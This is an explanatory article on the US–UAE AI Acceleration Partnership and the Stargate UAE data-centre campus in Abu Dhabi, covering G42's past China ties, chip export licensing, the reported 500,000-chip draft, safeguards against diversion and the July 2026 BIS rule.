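# The US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership and the Stargate UAE campus in Abu Dhabi

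## What did the United States and the UAE agree in May 2025, and who is building the campus?

The US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership ("the framework") is an agreement between the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) to cooperate on artificial intelligence and protect the technology involved. The two governments announced it in May 2025, during President Donald Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, along with a plan for a data-centre campus there that would draw 5 gigawatts of electricity once complete. The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt computing cluster. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, leads the project, and its partners are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

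The industry sizes its sites in gigawatts, a unit of electrical power, because electricity limits how many chips a building can run. A site drawing one gigawatt around the clock uses roughly as much electricity in a year as a city the size of San Francisco, according to *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*, a blog post from the engineering society IEEE ComSoc that draws on a Wall Street Journal report.

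### Why the chips need American permission

American companies, Nvidia above all, design most of the leading AI chips, and US law lets the government decide where those chips may go. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls. An exporter must get a licence from BIS to send a controlled item to a given buyer in certain countries, which in May 2025 included the UAE.

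The controls exist largely because of diversion, in which chips reach a buyer or country that BIS did not approve to receive them. The Biden administration restricted AI chips worldwide in part to keep them out of China, where they could strengthen the military, according to a Reuters story in Malay Mail (2025). The UAE was an awkward case because it is an old ally of the United States but its largest trading partner is China. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud both operate there, and a source told Reuters in February 2025 that organised smuggling of AI chips to China was operating from several countries, including the UAE, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, also a Reuters story.

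G42 raised the same worry more acutely. Founded in 2018, the company works in cloud computing, data centres, health care and data analysis. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the president. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Huawei, which is under US sanctions, had provided G42's technology infrastructure, and that American officials were pressing G42 to break with its Chinese suppliers. It also reported that the CIA had produced a classified report on G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao (Fortune, 2023). Within weeks G42 announced that it was cutting those ties. Xiao told the Financial Times that the company "cannot work with both sides" (Fortune, 2024).

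In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider adding G42 to the Entity List, a BIS blacklist of foreign organisations that American companies may not freely supply (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military*, 2024). G42 denied the alleged connections to the Chinese government and its arms industry, and by February it had sold Chinese investments (Export Compliance Daily, *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure*, 2024). It is debatable how far the sale separated G42 from those investments. *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report by Senate Banking Democrats, cites press reports that the Chinese holdings went to a new investment firm, which the Bloomberg story in its notes identifies as Lunate, also of Abu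 Dhabi.

A deal with Microsoft changed G42's standing in Washington. In April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board (Microsoft 2024). The two companies also signed what their joint release calls an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement places the obligations on the companies, which consulted both governments before signing it. It sets binding standards on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Two months later, Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the deal a "positive development" because it had pushed out Huawei, Fortune reported.

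Doubts remain about G42's earlier years. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 technology had reached Huawei and helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. The report cited two sources for the transfer, according to Middle East Eye. If the report is true, the transfer happened before G42 broke with its Chinese suppliers, so it bears more on how far to trust the company's assurances than on whether it has kept them.

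### The rule withdrawn on 13 May

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule in its final days. The rule would have required a licence for certain advanced chips anywhere in the world, and it contained the first export controls on model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training, according to the law firm Steptoe. It also sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy without limit, and countries such as China and Russia could not buy at all. The UAE was in the middle tier, where purchases were capped, along with Switzerland, India, Saudi Arabia and Israel, The National (2025) reported.

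Companies were to start complying with the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025, but the Commerce Department announced on 13 May that it was withdrawing the rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security said the requirements would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by putting them in the second tier. The bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised to formalize the withdrawal through a regulation and issue a replacement later.

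The decision removed a cap on chip purchases that was about to apply to the UAE, but it did not allow unrestricted exports there. That same week, a Commerce official said new BIS guidance effectively required the department's approval for the Gulf deals, according to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025). When the two presidents met in Abu Dhabi, the campus still depended on licences that BIS had yet to grant. Five months later, Federico Maccioni of Reuters also wrote that such deals would require export licences.

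Senate Banking Democrats list the withdrawal among at least ten decisions in the UAE's favour. The decisions came after Emirati-linked entities reportedly invested half a billion dollars in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, four days before Trump's inauguration. The senators write of "the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. Their evidence is mostly press reporting and a sequence of dates, which justifies asking the question but does not show that the investment bought the policy.

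### What the governments announced

Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the unveiling of the campus on 15 May at Qasr Al Watan, the presidential palace. The main document is the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). It describes a 10-square-mile site, powered by nuclear, solar and gas plants, from which American cloud companies could serve the nearly half of the world's population living within 2,000 miles of the UAE. G42 would build the campus, and several US companies would help to operate it. The computing power would be "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Google. The UAE committed to "stringent measures to prevent diversion", and the two sides were to tighten checks on customers' identities. Howard Lutnick,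 the commerce secretary, went a little further in his own remarks, promising that American companies would operate the data centres.

In a fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the White House said that the two countries had signed an AI agreement that day. It said the UAE had committed under the agreement to invest in American data centres to match those at home, and to align its national security regulations more closely with those of the United States, with strong protections against diversion.

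Neither document contains an American promise to supply chips. Reuters reported at the time, in a story carried by KSL, that the White House and the Commerce Department had not mentioned wider access to chips, although unnamed sources had spoken of up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year.

The framework statement is four short paragraphs long. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs published it on 16 May as *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025). The US Department of Commerce published the same text under the same title, a day earlier according to Axios. The governments "have agreed to establish" the partnership on the basis of "a set of joint commitments", which the statement does not list. The United States "will facilitate deeper technology cooperation", including the launch of a 1-gigawatt data centre within the planned 5-gigawatt campus, so long as the site meets American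 security standards. Both governments will work to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States. Within 30 days, they will set up a working group to implement and monitor the framework.

Most of these are statements of intent, and only the working group has a deadline. The promise to "facilitate" cooperation is loose enough that BIS could turn down a licence application without obviously breaking it. The statement doesn't specify a sum of money, a number of chips or a procedure to follow if one side falls short.

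The signed agreement presumably contains more than the joint statement. The White House's account of the agreement includes the matching investment and the alignment of security regulations, and neither is in the statement. A later official remark also suggests that the agreement goes further. After the two countries' working group met on 26 March 2026, the State Department reaffirmed its commitment to the agreement, "including continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). None of the official announcements of May 2025 had described chip access that plainly. The governments did not attach the agreement to those announcements, and no public copy seems to exist, so outsiders cannot tell which of its terms are legally binding.

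### Five gigawatts, one gigawatt, 200 megawatts

A week after the unveiling, on 22 May, the companies announced Stargate UAE. Their joint release, SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), gives three sizes that press accounts often confuse. The whole campus is 5 gigawatts, and Stargate UAE takes up 1 gigawatt of that. The first stage of Stargate UAE is 200 megawatts, or 4 per cent of the campus, and the partners expected it to go live in 2026. They gave no date for the remaining 800 megawatts or for the campus's other 4 gigawatts.

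Only that first stage was settled at launch. The rest "hasn't been finalized", according to IEEE ComSoc, and Emirati leaders were still looking for other tenants. It was still unsettled in October 2025, when Talal Al Kaissi, an executive at G42, told a Dubai conference that the company was "in deep discussions" with other American cloud companies about the remaining 4 gigawatts. Maccioni also reported that, according to earlier Reuters sources, security concerns about China had kept the campus deal itself from being final. Possible tenants included Google, Microsoft and the chip companies AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025).

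Even official sources do not consistently distinguish Stargate UAE from the larger campus. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, Al Otaiba (2025), the UAE's ambassador in Washington, called the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE the "first mover" under the framework. In a second version with the same date, also on the embassy's website, he used that phrase for the entire 5-gigawatt campus. Both versions list 200 megawatts planned for 2026, the only part with a date.

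### Who does what at Stargate UAE

G42 is building the cluster through its data-centre company Khazna, according to Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE* in Gulf News. G42 is also paying for the construction of the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc. The launch documents do not state who buys the chips, which are a large part of the cost of an AI data centre. The partners disclosed no total. One unnamed source told Axios that the new Emirati investments through G42 could reach $20 billion, with $8 billion to $10 billion going to the Gulf and a similar sum to the United States (*OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi*, 2025).

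OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle operate the cluster, but the SoftBank Group release does not specify how they divide the work. Their role fits Lutnick's promise that Americans would run the data centres on Emirati soil, an arrangement Washington counted as a safeguard. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the platform would let every Emirati government agency and commercial institution connect its data to advanced AI models.

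Nvidia supplies the computers, its Grace Blackwell GB300 systems, which combine general-purpose processors with AI chips. These systems need export licences, so the companies' agreement was not enough for Nvidia's part of the plan to go ahead. Cisco provides the network and its security, which Cisco describes in its release as "zero-trust", meaning that the network checks each user and device every time instead of trusting those already inside.

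The role of SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, is less clear. The release names it as part of the collaboration but doesn't describe its task, and its chairman, Masayoshi Son, said only that SoftBank was "proud to support" the project. Nothing in the launch documents confirms that SoftBank is putting money into the Abu Dhabi site, though that would be a reasonable guess. SoftBank had launched the original Stargate, a programme of data centres in the United States, with OpenAI and Oracle in January 2025, and the Emirati deal was meant to send money into that programme.

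MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-owned fund that invests in AI, was already an investor in the American Stargate when Stargate UAE began, as IEEE ComSoc noted. It is not a partner in the Abu Dhabi project.

### The matching investment

According to the White House, the UAE commits to "invest in, build, or finance" data centres in the United States that are "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". David Sacks, then the administration's AI adviser, described the deal in nearly the same terms. Read literally, this means that if the UAE finished all 5 gigawatts in Abu Dhabi, it would have to support at least 5 gigawatts in the United States, whatever the cost.

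Press reports recast the UAE's commitment in terms of money. Axios reported that the UAE would invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it put into the campus, and Fox Business' *Trump enlists OpenAI to help launch first installment of Stargate Project* attributed the dollar-for-dollar formula to OpenAI. OpenAI's own announcement, *Introducing Stargate UAE*, is vaguer, mentioning "dual investments" and Emirati money for the American Stargate but no ratio. Equal spending could easily produce unequal capacity, because a dollar does not buy the same amount of data centre in Texas as in Abu Dhabi.

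The official wording also gives the UAE flexibility. A loan would count as financing, and a minority share in a project that others were going to build anyway might count too. There is no deadline, and no rule on whether money MGX had already promised to Stargate counts towards the total. The two governments' joint statement does not mention matching.

### What OpenAI promised the UAE

Stargate UAE was the first deal under OpenAI for Countries, which the company had introduced two weeks earlier. OpenAI (2025) offers governments help building data centres in their own countries, a version of ChatGPT adapted to the local language and culture, work on security, and a start-up fund with money from both sides. In return, the partner country invests in the wider Stargate project. OpenAI was aiming for ten such deals in the first phase, all in coordination with the US government.

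For the UAE, OpenAI listed the 1-gigawatt cluster and support in using its tools in government, energy, health care, education and transport, but not the start-up fund. The company also wrote that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". Axios reported that the whole population would get ChatGPT Plus, which cost $20 a month. Emirates 24/7's *No Free ChatGPT Plus Subscriptions in the UAE* (2025) corrected this within a week, explaining that the agreement included no free subscriptions and that people in the UAE could already use the free version. Khaleej Times traced the rumour to the "nationwide" line in OpenAI's release, which does not mention ChatGPT Plus.

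OpenAI was working with G42 on a version of ChatGPT tuned to the UAE's language, political outlook and limits on speech, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026). OpenAI officials said it was for the government's own use, which is narrower than a service for every citizen. OpenAI also now lets business and education customers have their ChatGPT requests processed inside the country, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*.

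## How many chips were discussed, and what safeguards were attached?

The official announcements of May 2025 did not specify a number of chips. Most later accounts repeat a figure of 500,000 a year, which comes from unnamed people who described a draft agreement to reporters.

On 13 May, two days before the unveiling in Abu Dhabi, Bloomberg reported that the draft would let the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year until 2027 (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025, *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*). One-fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres in the country. On 15 May, Reuters reported the same yearly figure and split, citing two sources (Freifeld, *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips*). The sources said the arrangement would last at least through 2027 and perhaps until 2030, and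 named Microsoft and Oracle as examples of companies that might take the American share.

Both stories said the terms could change, and one of Freifeld's sources said opposition inside the US government had grown over the previous day. The two outlets may have had some of the same sources. Their matching reports still make it likely that a draft with these numbers existed, but don't show that the governments signed it.

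The draft would have covered 1.5 million chips over three years, including 300,000 for G42, or 3 million in total if it ran to 2030. These figures count individual processors, not the large systems that hold dozens of them. The draft did not define an "advanced" chip. A working group was to decide that later, along with the security requirements.

The definition matters because each generation of chips is much more powerful than the last. Bloomberg's sources put G42's share at the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick. For 300,000 chips to match that, each would need the computing power of three to five H100s. Nvidia's GB200 has the power of about 2.5, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International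 Peace. The estimate therefore seems to be based on G42 buying newer chips as they came out. Under the Biden administration's diffusion rule, a foreign company that met strict security standards could have bought the equivalent of 320,000 H100s by 2027, so G42's share under the draft was three to five times as large.

Some accounts soon treated the draft as settled. On 16 May, *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, an analysis by Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, called it a "guaranteed import quota", although neither government had announced a guarantee. Two months later, even G42's one-fifth share was in doubt. US officials had discussed cutting off the company's direct access to chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report that a reader quoted on the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog. The first approval the Commerce Department announced for G42, in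 November 2025, covered the equivalent of 35,000 chips.

### From gigawatts to chips

A second way to estimate the number of chips, which doesn't depend on unnamed sources, is to divide the campus's power capacity by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power for servers, networking and cooling.

The analyst firm TrendForce estimated that a GB300 server with 72 chips draws about 140 kilowatts, or 1.94 kilowatts per chip. On that basis, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would power about 1,400 servers, or 100,000 chips, according to The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, wrote that the full 5-gigawatt campus would support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, The National (2025) reported. That is 2 kilowatts of site power per chip, close to TrendForce's figure.

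At 2 kilowatts per chip, the first stage would hold one year of G42's reported share. All of Stargate UAE would hold a year's supply of 500,000 chips, and the entire campus would hold five years' supply.

Other sources imply quite different amounts of power per chip. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog assumed that 1 gigawatt runs about a million top Nvidia chips, or about 1 kilowatt each, including cooling and power conversion. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) equated 35,000 Blackwell chips with a 100-megawatt data centre, or nearly 2.9 kilowatts each. The table also includes a purely illustrative row that adds 30 per cent to TrendForce's figure to cover cooling and other overheads.

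| Assumption | Power per chip | 200 MW | 1 GW | 5 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, overheads included | 1 kW | 200,000 | 1 million | 5 million |
| TrendForce, server only | 1.94 kW | 103,000 | 514,000 | 2.6 million |
| Heim, share of site power | 2 kW | 100,000 | 500,000 | 2.5 million |
| TrendForce plus 30 per cent | 2.5 kW | 79,000 | 396,000 | 2 million |
| Just Security | 2.9 kW | 70,000 | 350,000 | 1.75 million |

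The lowest power figure is hard to reconcile with the GB300, because the server TrendForce describes draws nearly twice as much per chip before cooling. Much of the remaining spread depends on what the companies mean by a gigawatt. Developing Telecoms, a trade publication, described the 1 gigawatt as "IT load", the power that reaches the computers, excluding cooling. The Commerce Department wrote only "1GW AI Datacenter" in its release. If the figure covers everything on the site, 200 megawatts probably means between 70,000 and 100,000 GB300 chips.

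### The safeguards and who stated them

The governments published their security commitments in general terms, and further details came from officials, companies and the press:

- The White House announced the protections against diversion and the alignment of Emirati security regulations with American ones, but did not name the regulations.
- The US Department of Commerce announced the tighter customer checks and the limits on which cloud companies may use the campus.
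- Lutnick promised that American companies would operate the data centres but gave no share. The usual figure of about 80 per cent comes from outside government, for example from Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in an interview with The Cipher Brief. It matches the split in the reported draft.
- Emirati organisations that acquire the chips will work within a "Regulated Technology Environment", with regular audits, third-party validation and oversight by both governments. Al Otaiba described it two weeks after the announcement.
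- G42 must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", a condition that the Commerce Department attached to its approval in November 2025, according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). The department confirmed that the requirements existed but did not spell them out. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, has urged BIS to clarify what such requirements are.

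The public texts set no limits on the UAE's AI ties with China. G42's earlier promise to break with Huawei binds only G42, so Emirati state funds can still invest in Chinese AI. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* proposed making continued access to chips conditional on limits to Gulf investment in Chinese chip and AI companies. More than a year later, Just Security found no visible Emirati concession on relations with China.

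### Smuggled chips, rented chips and stolen models

China could benefit from the campus in three ways, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others.

Diverting chips requires physically moving them, so inspectors can check for diversion by counting the chips. Software that reports a chip's location to Nvidia could help, but Patel and colleagues pointed out that anyone with physical access to the chip can fake the signal, so inspections remain necessary. Aligning Emirati regulations more closely with American ones could also help if it gave local customs officers the power to stop a shipment.

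A Chinese company could rent the chips over the internet, perhaps through a shell company in a third country, and train its model in Abu Dhabi. An inspector would still find every server in place. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) told The Cipher Brief that inspections could manage smuggling "pretty well" and that access through the cloud was the greater concern.

The main defence against remote access is knowing who the customer is, which is difficult even for experienced companies. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC made large numbers of AI chips that ended up with Huawei after a shell company placed the orders. Egan also noted that US law did not require American cloud providers to find out much about who used their chips. Aligning Emirati rules with American ones would therefore add little protection against remote access unless the two governments wrote stricter rules.

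In February 2026, G42 announced a technical answer, an "assurance compute framework" that Jacob Helberg, the under-secretary of state for economic affairs, praised before a House committee, according to *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026). The system, which the UAE Embassy calls a Common Operating Picture, uses cryptography to track every workload on a cluster and is supposed to show American officials in real time who is using the chips. This addresses remote access more directly than anything in the May 2025 announcements. However, it is a pilot and, in Helberg's words, "a voluntary framework", so G42 could presumably stop. It also depends on correct information about customers, because tracking a shell company's workloads would not reveal who is behind the company.

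The third risk is theft of model weights. An American company that serves its models from Abu Dhabi has to keep copies of the weights there. The weights may have cost billions of dollars to produce, but they fit into a few terabytes, and a thief who copies them can run the model anywhere. Counting servers or checking customer lists would not reveal the theft. Patel and colleagues recommended keeping weights in secure hardware that customers' software cannot reach, limiting how fast data can leave the building, and screening staff. Some of these measures may already be in place. Adamson, who had visited one Emirati data centre, described its controls as robust in many ways and said that many sites barred Chinese nationals from entering.

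American operators help with all three risks because the US government can hold them accountable under US law. But they don't remove the second risk, because US cloud companies also have limited visibility into what their customers do, as Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy noted.

### Would the chips reach China?

Members of both parties in Congress doubted the safeguards. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said such deals needed "scrutiny and verifiable guardrails". A group of Senate Democrats called the deals a "breathtaking rollback" of export controls and asked for protections against leaks to China and Russia.

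David Sacks replied that smuggling was easy to detect because someone could visit a data centre and count the racks. "These are server racks that are eight feet tall and weigh two tons," he told a conference in June 2025 (Alper, 2025, *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*). Lutnick cited the agreement, which he said contained "strong security guarantees" against diversion.

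Sacks was right that anyone who looked would notice a missing rack. But in March 2026 the Justice Department indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others over an alleged scheme that sent "massive quantities of servers" to China, according to *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'* (Combs, 2026). The charges are unproven, and the report does not link them to the UAE, but they suggest that size and weight alone don't stop smugglers. Counting racks also takes staff, and BIS had layoffs and a $20 million budget cut in 2025, according to the American Security Project. The bureau does keep an export control officer presence in the UAE.

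Sacks also argued that same month, after Iran had attacked the UAE, that Iran would not be bombing Emirati data centres if they were serving China. This is weak evidence, because Iran had its own reasons to strike sites with American ties, whoever was renting the chips. The campus's record is also too short to settle the question, since the UAE did not confirm its first delivery of advanced Nvidia chips under the partnership until May 2026.

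Neither of Sacks's arguments deals with remote access in any detail, and the safeguards on it have probably weakened. According to Just Security, Washington had limited Chinese use of Emirati data centres through conditions in export licences. The BIS rule of July 2026 removed the need for a licence for G42 and other approved buyers. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), keeps separate restrictions on prohibited uses and users, so it does not make every Chinese use lawful. But an exporter can apply those restrictions only to uses and users it can identify, while a licence could also require regular reports on who the customers were. Just Security also expected the change to make theft of model weights harder to prevent, because the US government would have less visibility into the sites and less legal authority over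 them.

### Would refusal send buyers to China?

Defenders of the deal argued that the UAE would build data centres with or without American chips. Sacks said of the Biden-era limits, "We're basically going to push them into the arms of China." He added that if Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years, "that means we lost".

China could not have supplied that many chips in 2025. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* cites public estimates that Huawei would produce about 400,000 AI chips that year, fewer than the draft would have allowed the UAE alone. Huawei's chips were also weaker than Nvidia's, and Chinese companies wanted them at home. Its first announced deployment abroad, in Malaysia, involved 3,000 chips. Patel and colleagues, who supported the deals, also thought Huawei lacked the capacity to export. They took this as a reason to act early and win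 the region's customers before China had chips to sell.

Their version of the argument is more persuasive, because data centres last for decades and customers rarely switch suppliers once they have built around one. In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, written for the Middle East Institute, Soliman (2026) similarly argued that clear American security standards give emerging markets a reason to choose US technology. But if China was years from offering an alternative, Washington had time to ask for more in return. Al Otaiba has since said that the UAE is "all in on American tech", which is what the defenders predicted, but also what one would expect from a buyer with no other supplier.

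### Computing power abroad and dependence on an autocracy

Some critics worried more about the UAE itself than about China. Jimmy Goodrich, a senior adviser to RAND, told Axios that the Gulf states wanted to be "the third leg of the stool" in AI, alongside the United States and China. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) compared the risk to America's old dependence on the region's oil in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*. Adamson pointed to the Gulf states' history of surveillance and human rights abuses, which would be a concern even if no Chinese customer used the chips.

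The seriousness of the risk depends on the number of chips. In a Carnegie commentary, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy set out rough thresholds. Tens of thousands of chips over two or three years would be a manageable risk. More than about 400,000 H100 equivalents over two years would put Emirati or Saudi companies on course for data centres as large as those leading AI developers use, and more than a million for a single company by 2027 could be enough for the world's largest training cluster. G42's share of the reported draft met or exceeded the highest threshold. The 35,000 chips approved in November 2025 fell within the lowest range, but the July 2026 rule sets no ceiling, and Just Security concluded that G42 could now buy millions.

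Defenders answered that the campus would add to American computing power, since US companies would use most of it and the United States was short of electricity for new data centres. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) took a middle position, supporting construction in the Gulf, with safeguards, as long as the United States and its closest allies kept the largest and most capable sites. The framework's matching investment is consistent with this condition, but equal capacity in the United States would not stop Abu Dhabi from having the largest single site. Costs may limit the shift of computing to the Gulf more than policy does. Just Security estimated that, with even modest wartime delays and insurance costs, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States.

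The UAE would also depend on the United States, because AI chips last only three to five years and will need replacing. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy considered the threat to withhold future licences Washington's strongest means of enforcing its terms. The July 2026 rule weakened that threat by making licences unnecessary for approved buyers. Some of the threat remains, because the approval for G42 and its subsidiary Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, and BIS can change its rules again. But a future administration that tightened the rules would be withdrawing access the UAE already had, which is diplomatically harder than declining to grant a licence.

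## How did the United States approve the chip exports?

For more than a year after the two governments announced the framework, BIS approved chips for the UAE by licensing one buyer at a time. In July 2026 it issued a regulation that lets a short list of recipients buy chips without applying for a licence. BIS doesn't publish individual licences, so the public record of the earlier approvals depends on what companies and officials chose to disclose.

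### The delay after May 2025

The withdrawal of the diffusion rule left older Biden-era controls in place, and BIS still had to approve each sale to the UAE. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia had received an approval, according to Middle East Eye. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials were holding up the Emirati purchases because they feared China would get access to the chips. The officials were weighing new terms for the deal.

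Emirati investment also seems to have been a cause. Just Security reported that the Commerce Department authorised sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. Official documents do not confirm this, and the department's November 2025 announcement of G42's first approval does not mention investment. But Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, welcomed that approval and then immediately discussed Emirati investment in American data centres, energy and chip factories. When BIS lifted the licence requirement for some buyers in 2026, it announced in the same paragraph that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investment. Both governments evidently treated chips and investment as one bargain, though no public text makes a licence conditional on a payment.

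### The first licences

News of the first Nvidia licences under the Trump administration came in the autumn of 2025. The licences excluded G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. The 500,000 processors in the article's headline are the yearly figure from the reported draft agreement, not the number BIS had licensed.

Microsoft wrote in November that it had been the first company to obtain licences for the UAE from the Trump administration. It received them in September, under "updated and stringent technology safeguards" that it did not describe. The licences allowed it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 A100 chips, in the form of GB300s. Under Biden-era licences, it had already brought in the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, as a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s.

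The new licences look bigger than they were because they were measured in A100s, an Nvidia chip from 2020 with roughly a third of the computing power of its successor, the H100. Carnegie's figure for the slightly older GB200 is 2.5 H100s. If a GB300 is worth at least that much, Microsoft had permission for about 8,000 GB300s at most. The licences also don't show that BIS had approved anything for Stargate UAE, because Microsoft runs its own data centres in the UAE.

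### 35,000 chips for G42

On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's AI company, could each buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". This is a limit and does not commit either company to buy that many. The word "equivalent" presumably lets G42 choose other models with the same total computing power. The number refers to individual processors, which is also how Bloomberg read it, and would fill fewer than 500 servers of 72 chips each.

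The approval depended on the security and reporting requirements already described. The department added that BIS was still "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that some details were unsettled at the time of the announcement. According to The Star's *US opens advanced chip gateway to G42* (2025), the chips were to run inside G42's Regulated Technology Environment, which the department had approved. The department's own statement does not mention that system.

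The 35,000 authorised chips would fill only a third to a half of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts, which need between 70,000 and 100,000. According to Just Security, 35,000 was also about a third of what G42 had wanted for a single year. Yet TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that Peng Xiao said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring the full 200 megawatts online. For that to happen, at least half the chips would have to come under other licences that nobody has made public, perhaps held by OpenAI or Oracle.

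On the disclosed figures, G42's allowance was still more than four times the size of Microsoft's September licences, although the reported draft had reserved four-fifths of the chips for American companies. Two disclosures are too few to show whether BIS kept to that split.

### How the July 2026 rule works

Disputes inside the administration continued to slow exports into the summer of 2026. BIS ended the disputes on 10 July with a regulation that took effect the same day. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported a former Commerce official's view that the regulation left no room for further internal debate. BIS did not invite public comment beforehand because export control law exempts it from that requirement.

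The rule depends on the lettered groups into which BIS sorts countries. A country can be in several groups. Group A contains mostly US partners, and the D groups contain countries that raise a particular concern. Before July, the UAE was in D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 (missile technology).

Neither label has much to do with AI, but the UAE needed chip licences because it was in D:4. US regulations formally require a licence to send advanced computing items anywhere, but BIS enforces this only for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that are not also in A:5 or A:6. It also enforces the requirement against companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country such as China, wherever they operate, so the Dubai branch of a Chinese company needs a licence whatever group the UAE is in.

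According to the text in the Federal Register, BIS changed the UAE's position in four steps:

1. It took the UAE out of D:3 and D:4. Among other things, this lifted restrictions on American support for Emirati drone programmes.
2. It put the UAE in A:5, alongside NATO countries and other allies. Either of these moves would have been enough to end enforcement of the chip licence requirement for the whole country.
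3. It therefore kept the requirement for the UAE by name. For the most powerful chips, BIS announced that it would go on enforcing the worldwide requirement there. For a less powerful tier, it wrote the UAE into the regulation itself.
4. It exempted the recipients on a new approved-entity list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the regulations.

According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, the outcome preserves the old D:4 licence requirement "by express reference". So the UAE does not have quite the same standing as the other countries in A:5. Unlike a German company, an Emirati company must appear on a list to buy Nvidia's chips.

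Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), the main benefit of A:5 status, is similarly limited. This standing exception allows exports of many military and dual-use items without individual licences, subject to conditions and record-keeping. In the UAE, only some of the recipients on the list can use it.

### Who may buy without a licence

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence | STA | Expiry |
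|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| State-owned companies and government contractors | No, unless BIS adds them | No, unless BIS adds them | – |

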